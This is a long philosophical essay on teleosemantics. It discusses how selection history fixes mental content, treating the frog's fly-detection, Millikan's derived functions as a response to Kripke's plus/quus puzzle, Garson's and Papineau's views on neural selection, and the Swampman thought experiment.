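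The distality problem affects other approaches besides Neander's. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, find that theories relying only on information, without functions, also assign contents at the wrong distance. Dretske's solution required that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distal thing, so that no fixed list of proximal signs could be what it represents. This would deny content to perceptual systems that work from birth, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. If Balthazar is right, a theorist has good reason to consider what animals do with a representation as well as what causes it. For example, someone who sees a chair may walk over and sit on it, and that action involves the chair itself rather than the pattern of light reaching the eye.

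### Martínez and Artiga: a fly

Other philosophers have tried to account for all the properties that helped frogs survive. Nicholas Agar combines them, holding that the signal represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga objects that such a list would also have to include *non-poisonous* and *fitness-enhancing*, and that no scientist describes what animals represent in such terms.

Manolo Martínez asks why being small, dark and edible occurred together so reliably. Selection could not have favoured frogs for snapping at small, dark things unless something had kept such things edible over many generations. They stayed edible because they belonged to a natural kind, a group in which common processes maintain many shared properties. On his view, the frog's signal represents that kind, so it is correct if there is a fly. To choose among kinds, he starts with the properties that the mechanism has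 the function of indicating and takes the smallest naturally maintained cluster that includes them all. Without this restriction, the signal might represent the whole Earth, if the planet is a self-regulating system that keeps flies edible.

Artiga makes two objections. First, the retinal pattern also occurred reliably with the other properties, and Martínez cannot exclude the pattern because he does not consider what the consumer needs. Second, some representations are of things like redness, which may not form a natural kind.

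Artiga's own theory, like Millikan's, begins with the properties that the consumer needed. The signal represents whichever of these best explains why the others occurred together. His main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide it to its prey with about 95 per cent success. Suppose that dragonflies ate only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito helps explain why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it has wings or is nutritious. The neurons would therefore represent mosquitoes. Similarly, the brain state of a honeybee collecting water to cool the hive represents water, because being H2O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools.

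If frogs ate only flies, their signal would likewise represent flies. But animals rarely eat only one kind of prey. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and none of these explains all the others. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, which *bug* expresses approximately. The same would be true of a frog with a varied diet. On this theory, the content includes a list of alternatives whenever the kinds of prey have no common explanation.

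### Whether matching our intuitions brings the circle back

Artiga requires that a solution to the indeterminacy problem not assign contents that differ greatly and systematically from those assigned by science and common sense. This is because, as Neander pointed out, a theory could remove all indeterminacy and still be terrible, for example if it held that every mental state represents that today is Tuesday. But Artiga also suggests that a close match with our intuitions would be enough to make his theory well motivated. A critic could reply that choosing a rule because it gives the contents we expect relies on our grasp of content.

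Using intuitions only as evidence is not circular, just as it is not circular to guess a desire's function from what the person wants. Artiga's rule is stated in terms of consumers, causes and explanations, not what anyone thinks frogs represent.

Intuitions cannot, however, explain why one condition sets the standard and another does not. Jared Warren faced this problem when asked why clearheaded dispositions should determine what Jones means. If the only reason for preferring *food* to *small, dark, moving thing* is that the frog's signal seems to be about food, then that reason depends on a judgement about content. Intuitions would also settle little, since philosophers who know all the same facts about the frog favour different contents.

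*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) argues that scientific practice cannot provide an independent test. Scientists studying the A2 cell, a nerve cell in the moth's ear, describe it in different ways. One study mentions a bat's echolocation calls, another the risk of predation by bats, and a third ultrasound. These descriptions correspond roughly to the options for the frog, so a theorist could find support for whichever option she preferred.

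Neander tried to avoid this problem by asking which content scientific explanations use. Scientists say the toad's T5(2) cells are sensitive to worm-like stimuli, and she inferred that the cells represent those stimuli rather than prey. *No Evidential Test* replies that the inference needs a further premise, that a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. That premise comes from Neander's own theory, so the scientific explanation does not independently support it.

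Neuroscientists routinely treat one neural state as representing several different things. Hacohen and Vishne (2024) draw the stronger conclusion that the state's content depends partly on what the scientists want to explain. If so, selection history alone could not determine when the frog's signal is correct. Heemskerk (2025) does not accept this picture of the science. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* defends the view that contents play a real part in neuroscientific explanations, against an argument by the philosopher Frances Egan. Scientists might also describe one state in several ways because the descriptions are useful for different purposes, which would not show that the state lacks a single correctness condition.

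Some of the answers have support independent of intuitions about content. Neander is right that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no animal had, and this helps determine which functions a visual system has. But it does not follow that a signal is correct whenever the system has responded as it should. Papineau can decide where the prey-catching system's job ends by asking which organ is at fault when something goes wrong, a question physiologists can answer without knowing what any signal means. Martínez has an independent reason for looking at natural kinds, but his restriction to the smallest cluster looks like a way of avoiding absurd contents.

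Millikan gives the strongest reason. Food explains why it was worth having a consumer that responded to the signal, as danger does for the beaver's slap. *Small, dark, moving thing* does not explain this, since a speck of dirt can also fit that description. Millikan also accepts an answer about the kimu that many people find absurd, so she can hardly have designed her rule to match their intuitions.

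Her reason gives no basis for choosing between *food*, *edible insect* and *flying insect*, since the pellet is a mistake on all three. They differ on whether a scrap of meat on a string is a mistake, but the frog's behavior doesn't help us choose, because it snaps at everything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bergman sees good reasons to think human beliefs do not share this indeterminacy. One may be that people use the same belief for many purposes. Someone who collects insects and someone who wants lunch will act differently on the belief that there is a fly on the table, and a theorist can use such differences to tell *fly* from *food*.

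## From inherited functions to learned concepts and the plus sign

A male hoverfly inherits the mechanism that turns him towards a meeting point with a female, but nobody inherits the ability to add, and no ancestor of Jones survived because she answered "125" to "68 + 57". If an item's function depends on what earlier items of its type did, it is hard to see how Jones's use of "+" could have a function. Critics of teleosemantics often make the same point about concepts such as *democracy* and *microwave oven*. Millikan answers that people inherited mechanisms for learning, and that such a mechanism can give a function to something entirely new.

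### The rat and the soap

Millikan starts with the learning of rats, which John Garcia studied. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will afterwards refuse any food that tastes the same. It will not avoid food that merely looks the same, or territory it explored shortly before it fell ill. She infers that rats have a specialised mechanism whose function is to make them follow a rule:

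*If you fall ill after eating something, never eat anything with that taste again.*

Following this rule is a means of following a more distal one, which is not to eat poison.

Suppose a rat eats soap and falls ill. The rule then requires the rat not to eat anything that tastes like soap. Millikan holds that avoiding the taste of soap immediately becomes one of the rat's purposes, even if no rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap before. A hoverfly acquires purposes in a similar way. When an image crosses his retina at a particular angle and speed, his purpose is to make one particular turn, perhaps one that no hoverfly has ever made. Unlike the hoverfly, the rat has to learn, because its nervous system must change permanently before it can do what its rule requires.

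Avoiding soap is a derived proper function of the change in the rat's nervous system. Roloff explains such functions by starting with mechanisms that are for producing something that bears a certain relation to something else. If a chameleon's colour serves as camouflage, the mechanism that arranges its pigments has the function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. On a leaf of an unusual green, it has the function of producing that green. The green skin then has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by producing skin of the right colour. Slightly simplified, Roloff's definition is that an item has F as a derived proper function if

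1. the mechanism that produced the item has the functions of producing such items and of bringing about F,
2. it brings about F by first producing such an item, and
3. it produced this item in at least roughly the Normal way.

Some critics regard derived functions as a separate kind of function, which Millikan's theory does not unify with the basic kind. Roloff replies that they are only redescriptions of basic functions. On this view, to say that this rat's new aversion is for avoiding soap is to say what its learning mechanism is for, given that the rat ate soap.

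Like an inherited purpose, a learned purpose may not benefit the animal. The rat still acquires the purpose of avoiding soap even if an infection caused its illness and soap is harmless to rats. It could even starve because it acquired the purpose of avoiding corn when corn was the only food within reach.

### The circus dog and the arithmetic lesson

A mechanism that responds only to tastes and illness could never produce a concept of addition, so Millikan's next example involves much more general learning. A circus poodle rides a bicycle, which none of its ancestors did. But dogs inherit mechanisms for learning whatever skills will get them fed in their environment, which for this dog is a circus. Balancing on the bicycle is therefore one of the dog's biological purposes, but making the audience laugh is not, because laughter plays no part in how such learning fed earlier dogs.

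These mechanisms could be even more general. Many psychologists once believed that all animals learn by the same principles. If they were right, an explanation of how learning had helped animals could not mention any one species' way of life. It would have to describe how animals group stimuli and actions as "the same", and how this grouping let them find the reliable causes of rewards often enough to benefit. Millikan points out that even such an abstract explanation would yield specific purposes when applied to a particular animal's history.

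She extends the idea to people as follows:

1. People learn concepts, and even new ways of learning, but a finite number of inherited mechanisms makes all this possible.
2. Each of these mechanisms has functions because of what it did for earlier people.
3. Training in arithmetic supplies the particular experience to which the mechanisms respond.
4. So the functions of the mechanisms, together with her training, determine what Jones means by "plus".

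Millikan expects people with the same mental equipment and the same training to mean the same thing. The exception would be someone whose reaction to "plus" came from a complete breakdown of her cognitive systems, since she might have no purpose in reacting to it.

Kripke's sceptic could accept all four steps and still ask why Jones's training gave her the purpose of adding rather than quadding. Her training included only finitely many sums, and her learning mechanisms evolved through only finitely many episodes. Millikan's reply depends on her account of a simpler creature with a finite history.

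### The quoverfly

The male hoverfly's rule specifies a turn for every angle and speed of the image on his retina. Millikan's quoverfly rule is the same, except that it requires no reaction to an image that moves in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. For an image at 60° moving in that direction at 505° per second, the hoverfly rule requires a turn of 60 − 50.5 − 180 = −170.5°, while the quoverfly rule requires the male to stay where he is.

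If no female has ever approached a male in a way that produced an image in this range, every successful chase in history fits both rules, just as every sum Jones has done fits both plus and quus. Millikan denies that hoverflies have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule, because fitting that rule is not what enabled their ancestors to catch females. The clause about 500° to 510° doesn't help explain their success, just as the colour of Millikan's fur-lined coat doesn't help explain its warmth.

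She then supposes that the same range is a blind spot, where the mechanism prevents any normal male from reacting to images at these speeds. The quoverfly rule now fits everything that healthy hoverflies are disposed to do, but Millikan still denies that following it is one of their purposes. Sitting still while an image crossed the blind spot never helped a hoverfly reproduce. Males reproduced only because of the turns they made, and those turns followed the hoverfly rule. On her view, a male who ignores a female in his blind spot fails to fulfil a purpose, although every other male would ignore her too.

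The blind spot is a hard case for a dispositional account. Smith might add correctly when he is rested, but even rested, healthy hoverflies don't react to these images, so there is no better disposition to judge the others by. Millikan can still count the lack of reaction as a failure.

Millikan's verdict is open to an objection based on Neander's principle that selection cannot favour a sensitivity no animal ever had. No hoverfly has ever responded to an image in the blind spot, so, according to the objection, responding to one cannot be among the male's purposes. Millikan can reply that the turns were for bringing males to females, and that the geometry of interception is the same at 505° per second as at 495°, so turning would still serve this end while sitting still would not. This is a good reason to say that the male has failed to catch a female he was supposed to catch. It is less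 clear that he has also failed to follow a rule about images, if selection never had the chance to favour following it at those speeds.

### Natural and artificial properties

Millikan's argument depends on treating the clause about 500° to 510° as an addition to a simpler rule. Someone who took the quoverfly rule as basic could instead describe the hoverfly rule as the quoverfly rule plus an extra clause about those speeds. Millikan admits that she is assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, which she thinks may amount to the difference between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. She does not defend this assumption, because she aims to solve Kripke's problem, not to vindicate the common-sense view of what the world contains.

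This would beg the question if the sceptic denied that there was any such difference, but he asks only which fact makes it true that Jones means plus. He doesn't dispute the laws of nature, and he needs ordinary arithmetic even to define quus. Millikan also distinguishes the sceptic's problem from Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, which concerns how we can know which properties are basic. A theory of what meaning consists in can rely on the difference between green and grue without explaining how anyone discovers it.

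The assumption is safe only if the difference doesn't depend on language or thought. Some philosophers hold that a property counts as natural only relative to the words people already use or the purposes they already have. If they are right, Millikan's explanation of meaning is circular because it relies on facts about meaning. Her solution therefore depends on realism about natural properties, which many scientists and philosophers accept for reasons unrelated to Kripke.

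Millikan's later work on concepts suggests why the difference would matter to a learner. As Papineau (2002) explains, she thinks our most basic concepts are of "substances", meaning things we can learn about on one occasion and expect to find the same on another. If you discover that Xavier knows Greek, he will still know it when you next meet him. Species are substances too, because much of what we learn about one member holds for others. A mechanism that formed concepts of arbitrary collections would not let a learner use past experience in this way, so selection would have tended to favour mechanisms that track natural kinds.

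Addition is not a substance, but it is also arguably more natural than quus. If you put 68 marbles with 57 marbles, you have 125 marbles, just as 3 and 4 make 7, and nothing changes when a heap reaches 57. If earlier people benefited from knowing how many things they would have after combining two collections, we would explain that benefit in terms of sums, without needing an exception at 57.

A dispositional theorist might now borrow the assumption and say that Jones means the most natural function that fits her answers. This would exclude quus without appealing to history, but it would not help with Smith, who forgets to carry. Adding each column separately fits his answers and, unlike quadding, is a simple procedure. To say that Smith is wrong about 19 + 19, we need to know what his procedure is for.

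### What Millikan leaves to psychology

Millikan does not say how lessons in arithmetic lead people to mean addition. She thinks the inherited rules for forming concepts are probably very abstract, and that it is the psychologist's job to discover them. Leaving this to psychologists is reasonable if we have already identified a function and only need to find out how the brain carries it out. But in Smith's case, the missing psychology affects which function his procedure has.

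Perhaps the mechanism Smith used to learn arithmetic is for acquiring practices that other people teach. His teachers were adding, so his procedure is for adding, and he has learned it badly. Roloff's definition allows for this because it requires only that the mechanism work in roughly the Normal way. A malformed habit of adding can still be for adding, just as a malformed heart is still for pumping, so on this view 28 is a mistake.

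Alternatively, the mechanism may be for keeping any procedure that has earned approval. If Smith's early exercises involved no carrying, adding the columns separately would have earned approval every time. His own history would support both procedures equally well, and it would be unclear whether 28 was a mistake. Both mechanisms are biologically possible, and Millikan's general argument is compatible with either.

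In a footnote, she considers how she can be sure that we don't all mean quus by "plus". She replies that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would be the right way to say so. So we could not use our own word to report that we had all been wrong about what it means. But the sceptic is asking what makes the word mean one thing and not the other, and her reply does not explain that.

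She has shown that a learned rule can set a standard that no ancestor met and that the learner is not disposed to meet, and that we can explain this without mentioning meaning. This result is important, but she has yet to show that addition is the standard for "+".

### How far derived functions reach

In a 2019 book, Garson doubted that derived functions could account for the full range of human concepts. A bee can perform a new dance by changing the angle or length of its run, but every dance is about the location of something. No combination of angle and length would produce a dance about communism. Garson concluded that derived functions have the same limits as a system that makes new signs by recombining old parts.

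Roloff answers that this limit applies to the bee's dance, not to derived functions in general. The mechanism that produces dances relates them only to sources of nectar, whereas a mechanism for forming concepts could relate concepts to almost anything the organism encounters. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism could have the function of producing a concept that collects and stores information about democracies. The mechanism would be doing what it evolved to do, even though the concept would be new.

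Such flexibility makes it harder to say what a new concept is about. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time is probably also hearing about elections, parliaments and a particular country. If the mechanism could form a concept of any of these, something must determine which one it has formed. The same problem arises when a child sees a page of sums, since each sum is an example of several functions.

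Concepts are also productive in that a single concept can apply to an unlimited number of cases. Derived functions explain this kind of productivity more easily. The hoverfly's rule determines a turn for every possible image without representing any of them, and a learned rule for "+" could likewise determine an answer for every pair of numbers. Jones does not need a separate purpose for 68 and 57 until she meets them, provided her training gave her the purpose of following the right rule.

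### Functions without copying

Selection also happens within a single life. An infant may discover that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one, and keep using the piercing cry for that reason. On Millikan's account, the cry can get a function from the learning mechanism that produced it. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that the cry can get a function directly. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population. He calls lasting longer "differential retention", and it requires no copying.

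Garson argues that selected functions are worth accepting because they explain why a trait exists and allow a trait to have a function it cannot perform. Both advantages remain if we replace reproduction with retention, so he regards the copying requirement as arbitrary.

The copying requirement does at least exclude some absurd cases. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting erosion. Kingsbury used this example in 2008 to argue against functions without copying. Garson first answered that the rocks were not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Critics then described rocks that do affect one another's erosion, because they grind against each other in the waves, tumble down a mountain together or spend a long time in a rock tumbler.

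In 2024 Garson changed the definition of a population to deal with these examples. Its members must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by changing one another's access to shared resources. Animals that drink from the same small pool qualify, whether they compete for the water or help each other reach it. Rocks in a tumbler do not, because they wear each other down without using anything the others need. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises a further difficulty about organisms that would acquire functions by competing with other species. Garson's answer would seem to depend on what he means by "the same type".

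Such cases are a problem for Millikan as well as Garson. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection that involves copying, yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned.

### Selection among synapses

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the theory to the brain. They imagine a rat in a new environment with edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons tends to respond to red things and another to blue things. Both connect to a third neuron, which makes the rat eat. The connections between neurons are called synapses, so there is a "red" synapse and a "blue" synapse.

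1. The rat meets a red thing. The red synapse becomes active, the rat eats and the food rewards it.
2. The rat meets a blue thing. The blue synapse becomes active and the rat tries to eat, but gets no reward.
3. As a result, the brain keeps the red synapse and eliminates the blue one.

The red synapse now has the function of causing the rat to eat, because the brain kept it for having that effect. Eating succeeds only when there is something edible, so on a consumer-based theory the synapse's activity represents something edible. Neander would say it represents something red. On both views, the rat has acquired a new representation without help from ancestors that met such objects.

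The example is deliberately simple, but Garson and Papineau think it resembles what brains do. An unexpected reward makes certain midbrain neurons release dopamine. A plausible hypothesis is that the dopamine strengthens whichever synapses have just contributed to the rewarded behaviour. The same account could apply to groups of synapses or longer pathways.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a single synapse is too small to represent anything like food. The receiving cell has access only to the chemicals that reach it, so the signal could convey at most how much of some chemical is present. Garson and Papineau reply that Cao assumes a signal represents its nearest cause. If a signal's content depends instead on what its consumer needs, even a very small signal can represent something outside the animal.

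Learning by association is a harder case. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before its dinner comes to expect food when the bell rings. Its brain strengthens connections between neurons that were active together, whether or not this had any useful effect. Because this involves no selection for effects, Garson and Papineau rely instead on derived functions from the inherited mechanism of association. Their theory therefore supplements Millikan's derived functions. An account of arithmetic learning probably needs both, since children learn from explanation and example as well as from rewards.

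Rewards alone would not settle what Smith means by the plus sign. If his exercises never required carrying, the synapses that made him add the columns separately would have survived because they produced answers his teacher approved of. Neural selection gives his procedure a function that comes from his own history, but that history would fit both ordinary addition and adding the columns without carrying.

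### Addiction and conflicting functions

If the products of learning already have derived functions, it may seem unnecessary to give them functions directly. Garson and Papineau use addiction to separate the two theories. Cocaine causes the brain to release dopamine without any of the benefits that the reward system evolved to secure. The dopamine strengthens the synapses that led to taking the drug, and these synapses make the user seek it again. They now seem to have the function of getting cocaine. Garson and Papineau argue that they cannot have derived this function from the reward system, because that system is for repeating behaviour that brought real biological rewards.

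Roloff replies that a mechanism can confer derived functions even when it isn't working in a fully Normal way. Otherwise Millikan could not say that a badly formed belief is still a belief. Although the drug caused the dopamine's abnormal release, the dopamine strengthens the synapses as it always has. Roloff argues that this is close enough to the Normal process for the synapses to have derived functions.

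His reply shows that they may have some derived function, but not that this function is to get cocaine. Millikan's rat acquired the purpose of avoiding harmless soap because its rule concerned any food that preceded illness, as the soap did. If the reward system's rule is to repeat whatever preceded a release of dopamine, the user acquires the purpose of taking cocaine. If its rule is to repeat whatever brought food or some other benefit, he does not. As with Smith, the function depends on a description of the learning mechanism that neither theory provides.

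Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory gives one trait conflicting functions. A cocaine user's reward system would have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and an acquired function of pursuing cocaine in preference to them. Garson accepts the conflict and points out that traditional theories permit such conflicts too, since selection among groups can favour a trait that selection among individuals opposes. This is a fair answer about functions, but it is less satisfactory for a theory of correctness, which would need a way to decide which function sets the standard when two functions give a representation incompatible correctness conditions.

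### Keeping and discarding concepts

Garson and Papineau suggest that selection might also explain more sophisticated concepts, and they draw on Millikan's 2017 book. Millikan proposes that people have mechanisms, called unitrackers, for recognising the same thing or kind of thing on different occasions. We keep a new unitracker if it leads to judgements that agree with one another, and change or abandon it if the judgements conflict.

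Suppose someone's unitracker responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation as though they were one substance. He eats cotton candy and judges that the substance is sweet. Later he eats fibreglass and judges that it isn't. The contradiction gives him a reason to divide the unitracker in two or get rid of it. Contradiction is a semantic notion, so a theorist who wants to avoid circularity must describe this test as a mechanism that responds to pairs of inner states because of how they are built and used.

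A similar test could correct someone who had begun to quadd. She would calculate that heaps of 68 and 57 marbles make 5, then count all the marbles and get 125. But the test works only after she has tried a sum for which plus and quus give different answers. For numbers too large for anyone to add or count, no such conflict will ever arise, and the case for plus rests entirely on Millikan's principle that an exception that explains nothing is not part of the rule.

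## Swampman and the dependence of meaning on history

On Millikan's account, what Jones means by "+" depends on her training and on what learning mechanisms like hers did for earlier people. A physical copy of Jones with no training and no ancestors would mean nothing by "+". But the copy would also answer "125" to "68 + 57", and many philosophers find it absurd to deny that the copy understood the question.

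The best-known story about such a copy comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined himself standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

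Davidson thought that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on their past dealings with the world, so he did not intend the story as an objection to historical theories. Swampman cannot remember the friends he greets, because he has never met them. Davidson wrote that his replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place", and he did not see how the sounds it made could mean anything.

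In her 1984 book, Millikan had imagined a similar double, formed when randomly moving molecules happened to come together, and denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with the double's lack of a personal past, while she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one.

### The argument from a duplicate

Critics of teleosemantics, including Jerry Fodor, keep Davidson's story but reject his conclusion. They argue as follows.

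1. Swampman is a physical duplicate of Davidson.
2. Physical duplicates think alike.
3. Davidson has thoughts, so Swampman has thoughts too.
4. Swampman has no selection history.
5. So a creature can have thoughts without a selection history.

The second premise is too strong as it stands. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) imagines a swamp duplicate of himself and has doubts about whether it could think about his wife or Nelson's Column, since it has had no contact with either. But the argument only needs Swampman to share some of the original person's thoughts. It seems odd to deny that Swampman can notice that he is standing in water and that the bank would be a drier place to sit. If he can think this, and the thought is true, then a thought can be correct without any selection history.

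### Real kinds and the swampcow

Karen Neander replied to the argument in 1996 by comparing Swampman with a "swampcow". Biologists classify animals by descent, so if lightning produced a perfect copy of a cow, the copy would not be a cow. Swampman is not human for the same reason.

Millikan agrees about the biology but asks why anything should depend on how biologists use a word. She recalls William James's story of campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them. They had been to the north, west, south and east of the squirrel, but never behind it. Going round something usually involves both, so ordinary usage does not settle whether they went round the squirrel. Whether Swampman "thinks" might likewise be just a choice about how to use the word.

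She argues that it is more than this by appealing to what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind are alike for a reason, so we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Humans are a real kind for the same reasons, so there can be a science of human psychology.

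Davidson and Swampman also belong to a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. But it does not follow that Swampman belongs to a kind with the rest of us. Humans have a salivation reflex, so one might infer that Davidson probably has one, and therefore that Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts the conclusion but denies that anything in nature connects Swampman with humans in general, since he merely happens to match one of them. Lightning could equally have produced a starfish or the Eiffel Tower, so there is nothing about swamp creatures as such for a science to study.

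Nothing in Swampman can work properly or improperly. Millikan writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. Since nothing determines whether he uses his brain correctly, she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and in fact does not think at all.

Millikan's argument about kinds is weaker than her argument about functions. An intelligent creature from another planet would share no ancestors with us, but that wouldn't mean it couldn't think. She therefore needs a kind that includes all such thinkers but excludes Swampman, and common descent does not provide one.

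The argument about functions does not depend on how we classify Swampman. Suppose he sees a cow on a dark night and says "horse". We cannot explain why this would be a mistake by pointing out that he would say "cow" in daylight, because that explanation failed for Neil and at first Swampman has only dispositions. Anyone who credits him with thoughts has to find another explanation of how those thoughts could be mistaken.

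Millikan also thinks that only history, not dispositions, can determine which individuals someone is thinking about. She imagines the philosopher Hilary Putnam moving, without noticing, to a planet where everyone on Earth has a double. When he thinks about his wife, his history connects the thought with his wife on Earth, while his present dispositions connect it with her double.

### Papineau's comparison with water

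Papineau used to say that a good theory of representation could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), he explains that he changed his mind after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople.

Papineau thought it would clearly be wrong to kill Swamppeople, and first tried to explain this by saying that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. But most people think that cows are conscious and still eat them. Killing people seems worse because they make plans and form relationships, which they could not do without representations.

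David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar difficulty. They imagined a patient who can no longer form certain beliefs and receives a silicon implant to restore the ability. By a fluke, the implant has assembled itself overnight from stray molecules. If the implant worked perfectly, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no selection history.

In his new reply, Papineau treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O. In everyday life we identify water as a colourless, tasteless liquid that is safe to drink, and chemists found that H2O fits this description. In a world where a different substance, XYZ, fits it, a traveller dying of thirst would gladly drink XYZ. This is no evidence against the chemists' finding, which is about what fits the description in the actual world.

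Similarly, we identify beliefs and desires by the part they play in guiding action. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be the claim that states with a selection history play this part in the actual world. When we imagine Swamppeople, we care whether they have states that guide action in the right way, not where those states came from. Our intuitions about them are therefore no evidence against his claim. He accepts that large numbers of real Swamppeople would refute it.

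This reply even allows Swampman to have beliefs, provided "belief" refers to whatever would guide action in the situation we are imagining. He has none if the word always refers to the kind of state that guides action in the actual world. Papineau thought nothing essential to teleosemantics depended on which reading is right.

But being neutral about Swampman leaves Kripke's sceptic without a full answer. If Jones's history makes it true that she means addition, then a duplicate without that history does not mean addition, whether or not any such duplicate exists. If something else, such as physical structure or dispositions, could make it true that the duplicate means addition, then Jones has that too, and her history may be unnecessary.

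### Whether content is like water

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that mental content is not like water. As Papineau reports the objection, water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but nobody thinks that this is what being water consists in. Being H2O, by contrast, explains the features by which we recognise water. Selection history does not seem to explain the features by which we recognise beliefs. How a belief affects someone's behaviour now depends on the present state of her brain, which is why Swampman behaves just like Davidson.

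Schulte suggested a defense of teleosemantics. Perhaps our ordinary concept of representation includes the idea that someone who judges truly meets a standard, and selection history explains this standard.

Papineau rejects the suggestion. He argues that this function, like others, would give nobody a reason to meet the standard. It might be a standard only in the way that wearing a tie with a suit is "correct", but any theory that distinguishes true representations from false ones provides a standard of that kind, with or without history. In a footnote to his 2001 paper, Papineau had written that he never understood why anybody thought biology helped with normativity. He therefore disagrees with Millikan about one of the main attractions of her theory. Whether he is right depends on whether a theory without history can distinguish true representations from false ones.

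Papineau answers Schulte by asking what holds a natural kind together. The members of a kind share many features, and why those features go together in so many different things is a separate question from how each thing came to have them. For water, molecular structure answers both questions. But copies of *Moby Dick* are alike because printers copied them from the same original. Swallows, dragonflies and insect-eating bats all have sharp senses, swoop well and have large mouths or beaks, because selection favoured these features in animals that caught insects in flight.

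He argues that representational systems are a kind of this last sort. Animals that have them tend to share five features:

- One mechanism produces a signal and another uses it to fit behaviour to the animal's surroundings.
- A range of signals stands for a range of conditions, such as prey in different directions.
- The animal can recognise the same thing in varied circumstances, as when a monkey spots a leopard from different angles or partly hidden.
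- The system uses simpler representations, for example of edges, to produce more complex ones.
- The animal adjusts its responses through learning.

Common ancestry does not explain why these features go together, since sophisticated eyes, for example, have evolved dozens of times. Papineau explains the pattern by arguing that selection has repeatedly favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. On his view, to represent something is to have a state that selection shaped for this purpose. In 2001 he left the question of Swampman's beliefs open, but he now concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

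This is a good reply to the claim that only an animal's present structure could explain what representations have in common, but it is less helpful for explaining correctness. Selection may explain why so many animals have representational systems even if it doesn't determine whether a particular frog's signal is right or wrong. Papineau himself says that history is in a way peripheral to understanding representation, and that analysing it without history can be perfectly productive.

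### The first animal with a new signal

Papineau's comparison with water works only if nothing like Swampman exists. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many such creatures. In his example, a mutation gives an animal, C1, an inner state that no earlier animal had. When a certain kind of object is nearby, the state occurs and makes C1 respond in a way that helps her survive. Her offspring inherit the state and respond in the same way.

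According to teleosemantics, the state can represent the object in the offspring because it helped their mother, C1, survive. In C1 it represents nothing, since it has no selection history, yet she and her offspring behave identically. Every type of representation that evolved must have had a first owner like C1, so Peters concludes that the kind of actual case Papineau called a real threat is common. He thinks this holds even though evolution is gradual, because even a small change has to happen for the first time.

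C1 is real in a way that Swampman is not, but the intuition about her is weaker. People feel sure that Swampman thinks because he talks and makes plans, but it is less obvious that a simple animal's new state represented something the first time it occurred. A defender of teleosemantics could also reply that some of these new states had derived functions, which they got from older mechanisms.

The philosopher Graham Macdonald raised a further problem in 1989. If C1's state represents nothing, representing cannot be what helped her survive, so it is hard to see how selection could have begun to favour representation. Millikan's definition suggests an answer. The first hearts pumped blood before pumping was their function, and selection could favour them for it. C1's state likewise occurred when the object was present and caused a useful response, and selection could favour it for doing so.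 The state became a representation only later, once this had helped to explain why animals had it. C1's own state was therefore never correct or incorrect, though the responses it caused could be useful or useless.

### Swampman in the laboratory

Defenders of Swampman can accept everything Millikan says about kinds and instead use Swampman to test whether explanations in cognitive science depend on history. Suppose we send Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams study how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Their models predict his behaviour equally well and are equally useful for treating him if he is ill. Since Swampman's lack of history makes no difference, these explanations do not seem to depend on history. If we should define representation by its role in them, we should not define it by history.

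This argument uses Swampman to test whether the explanations still work without a history, and it does not assume that he has representations. Biologists similarly learn what makes a toad hunt by showing it pieces of cardboard, even though cardboard is not prey.

The comparison is convincing about prediction, but scientists also describe some of their subjects' answers as mistakes. If Swampman misjudged the length of a line, both teams would say that his visual system had got it wrong. The team studying him would be treating him as an ordinary man, whose visual system is supposed to do what other people's do. Once they learned where he came from, they could still predict his answers, but they would need a new reason for calling some of them wrong. His present abilities may provide one, as theories that explain representation without appealing to history try to show.

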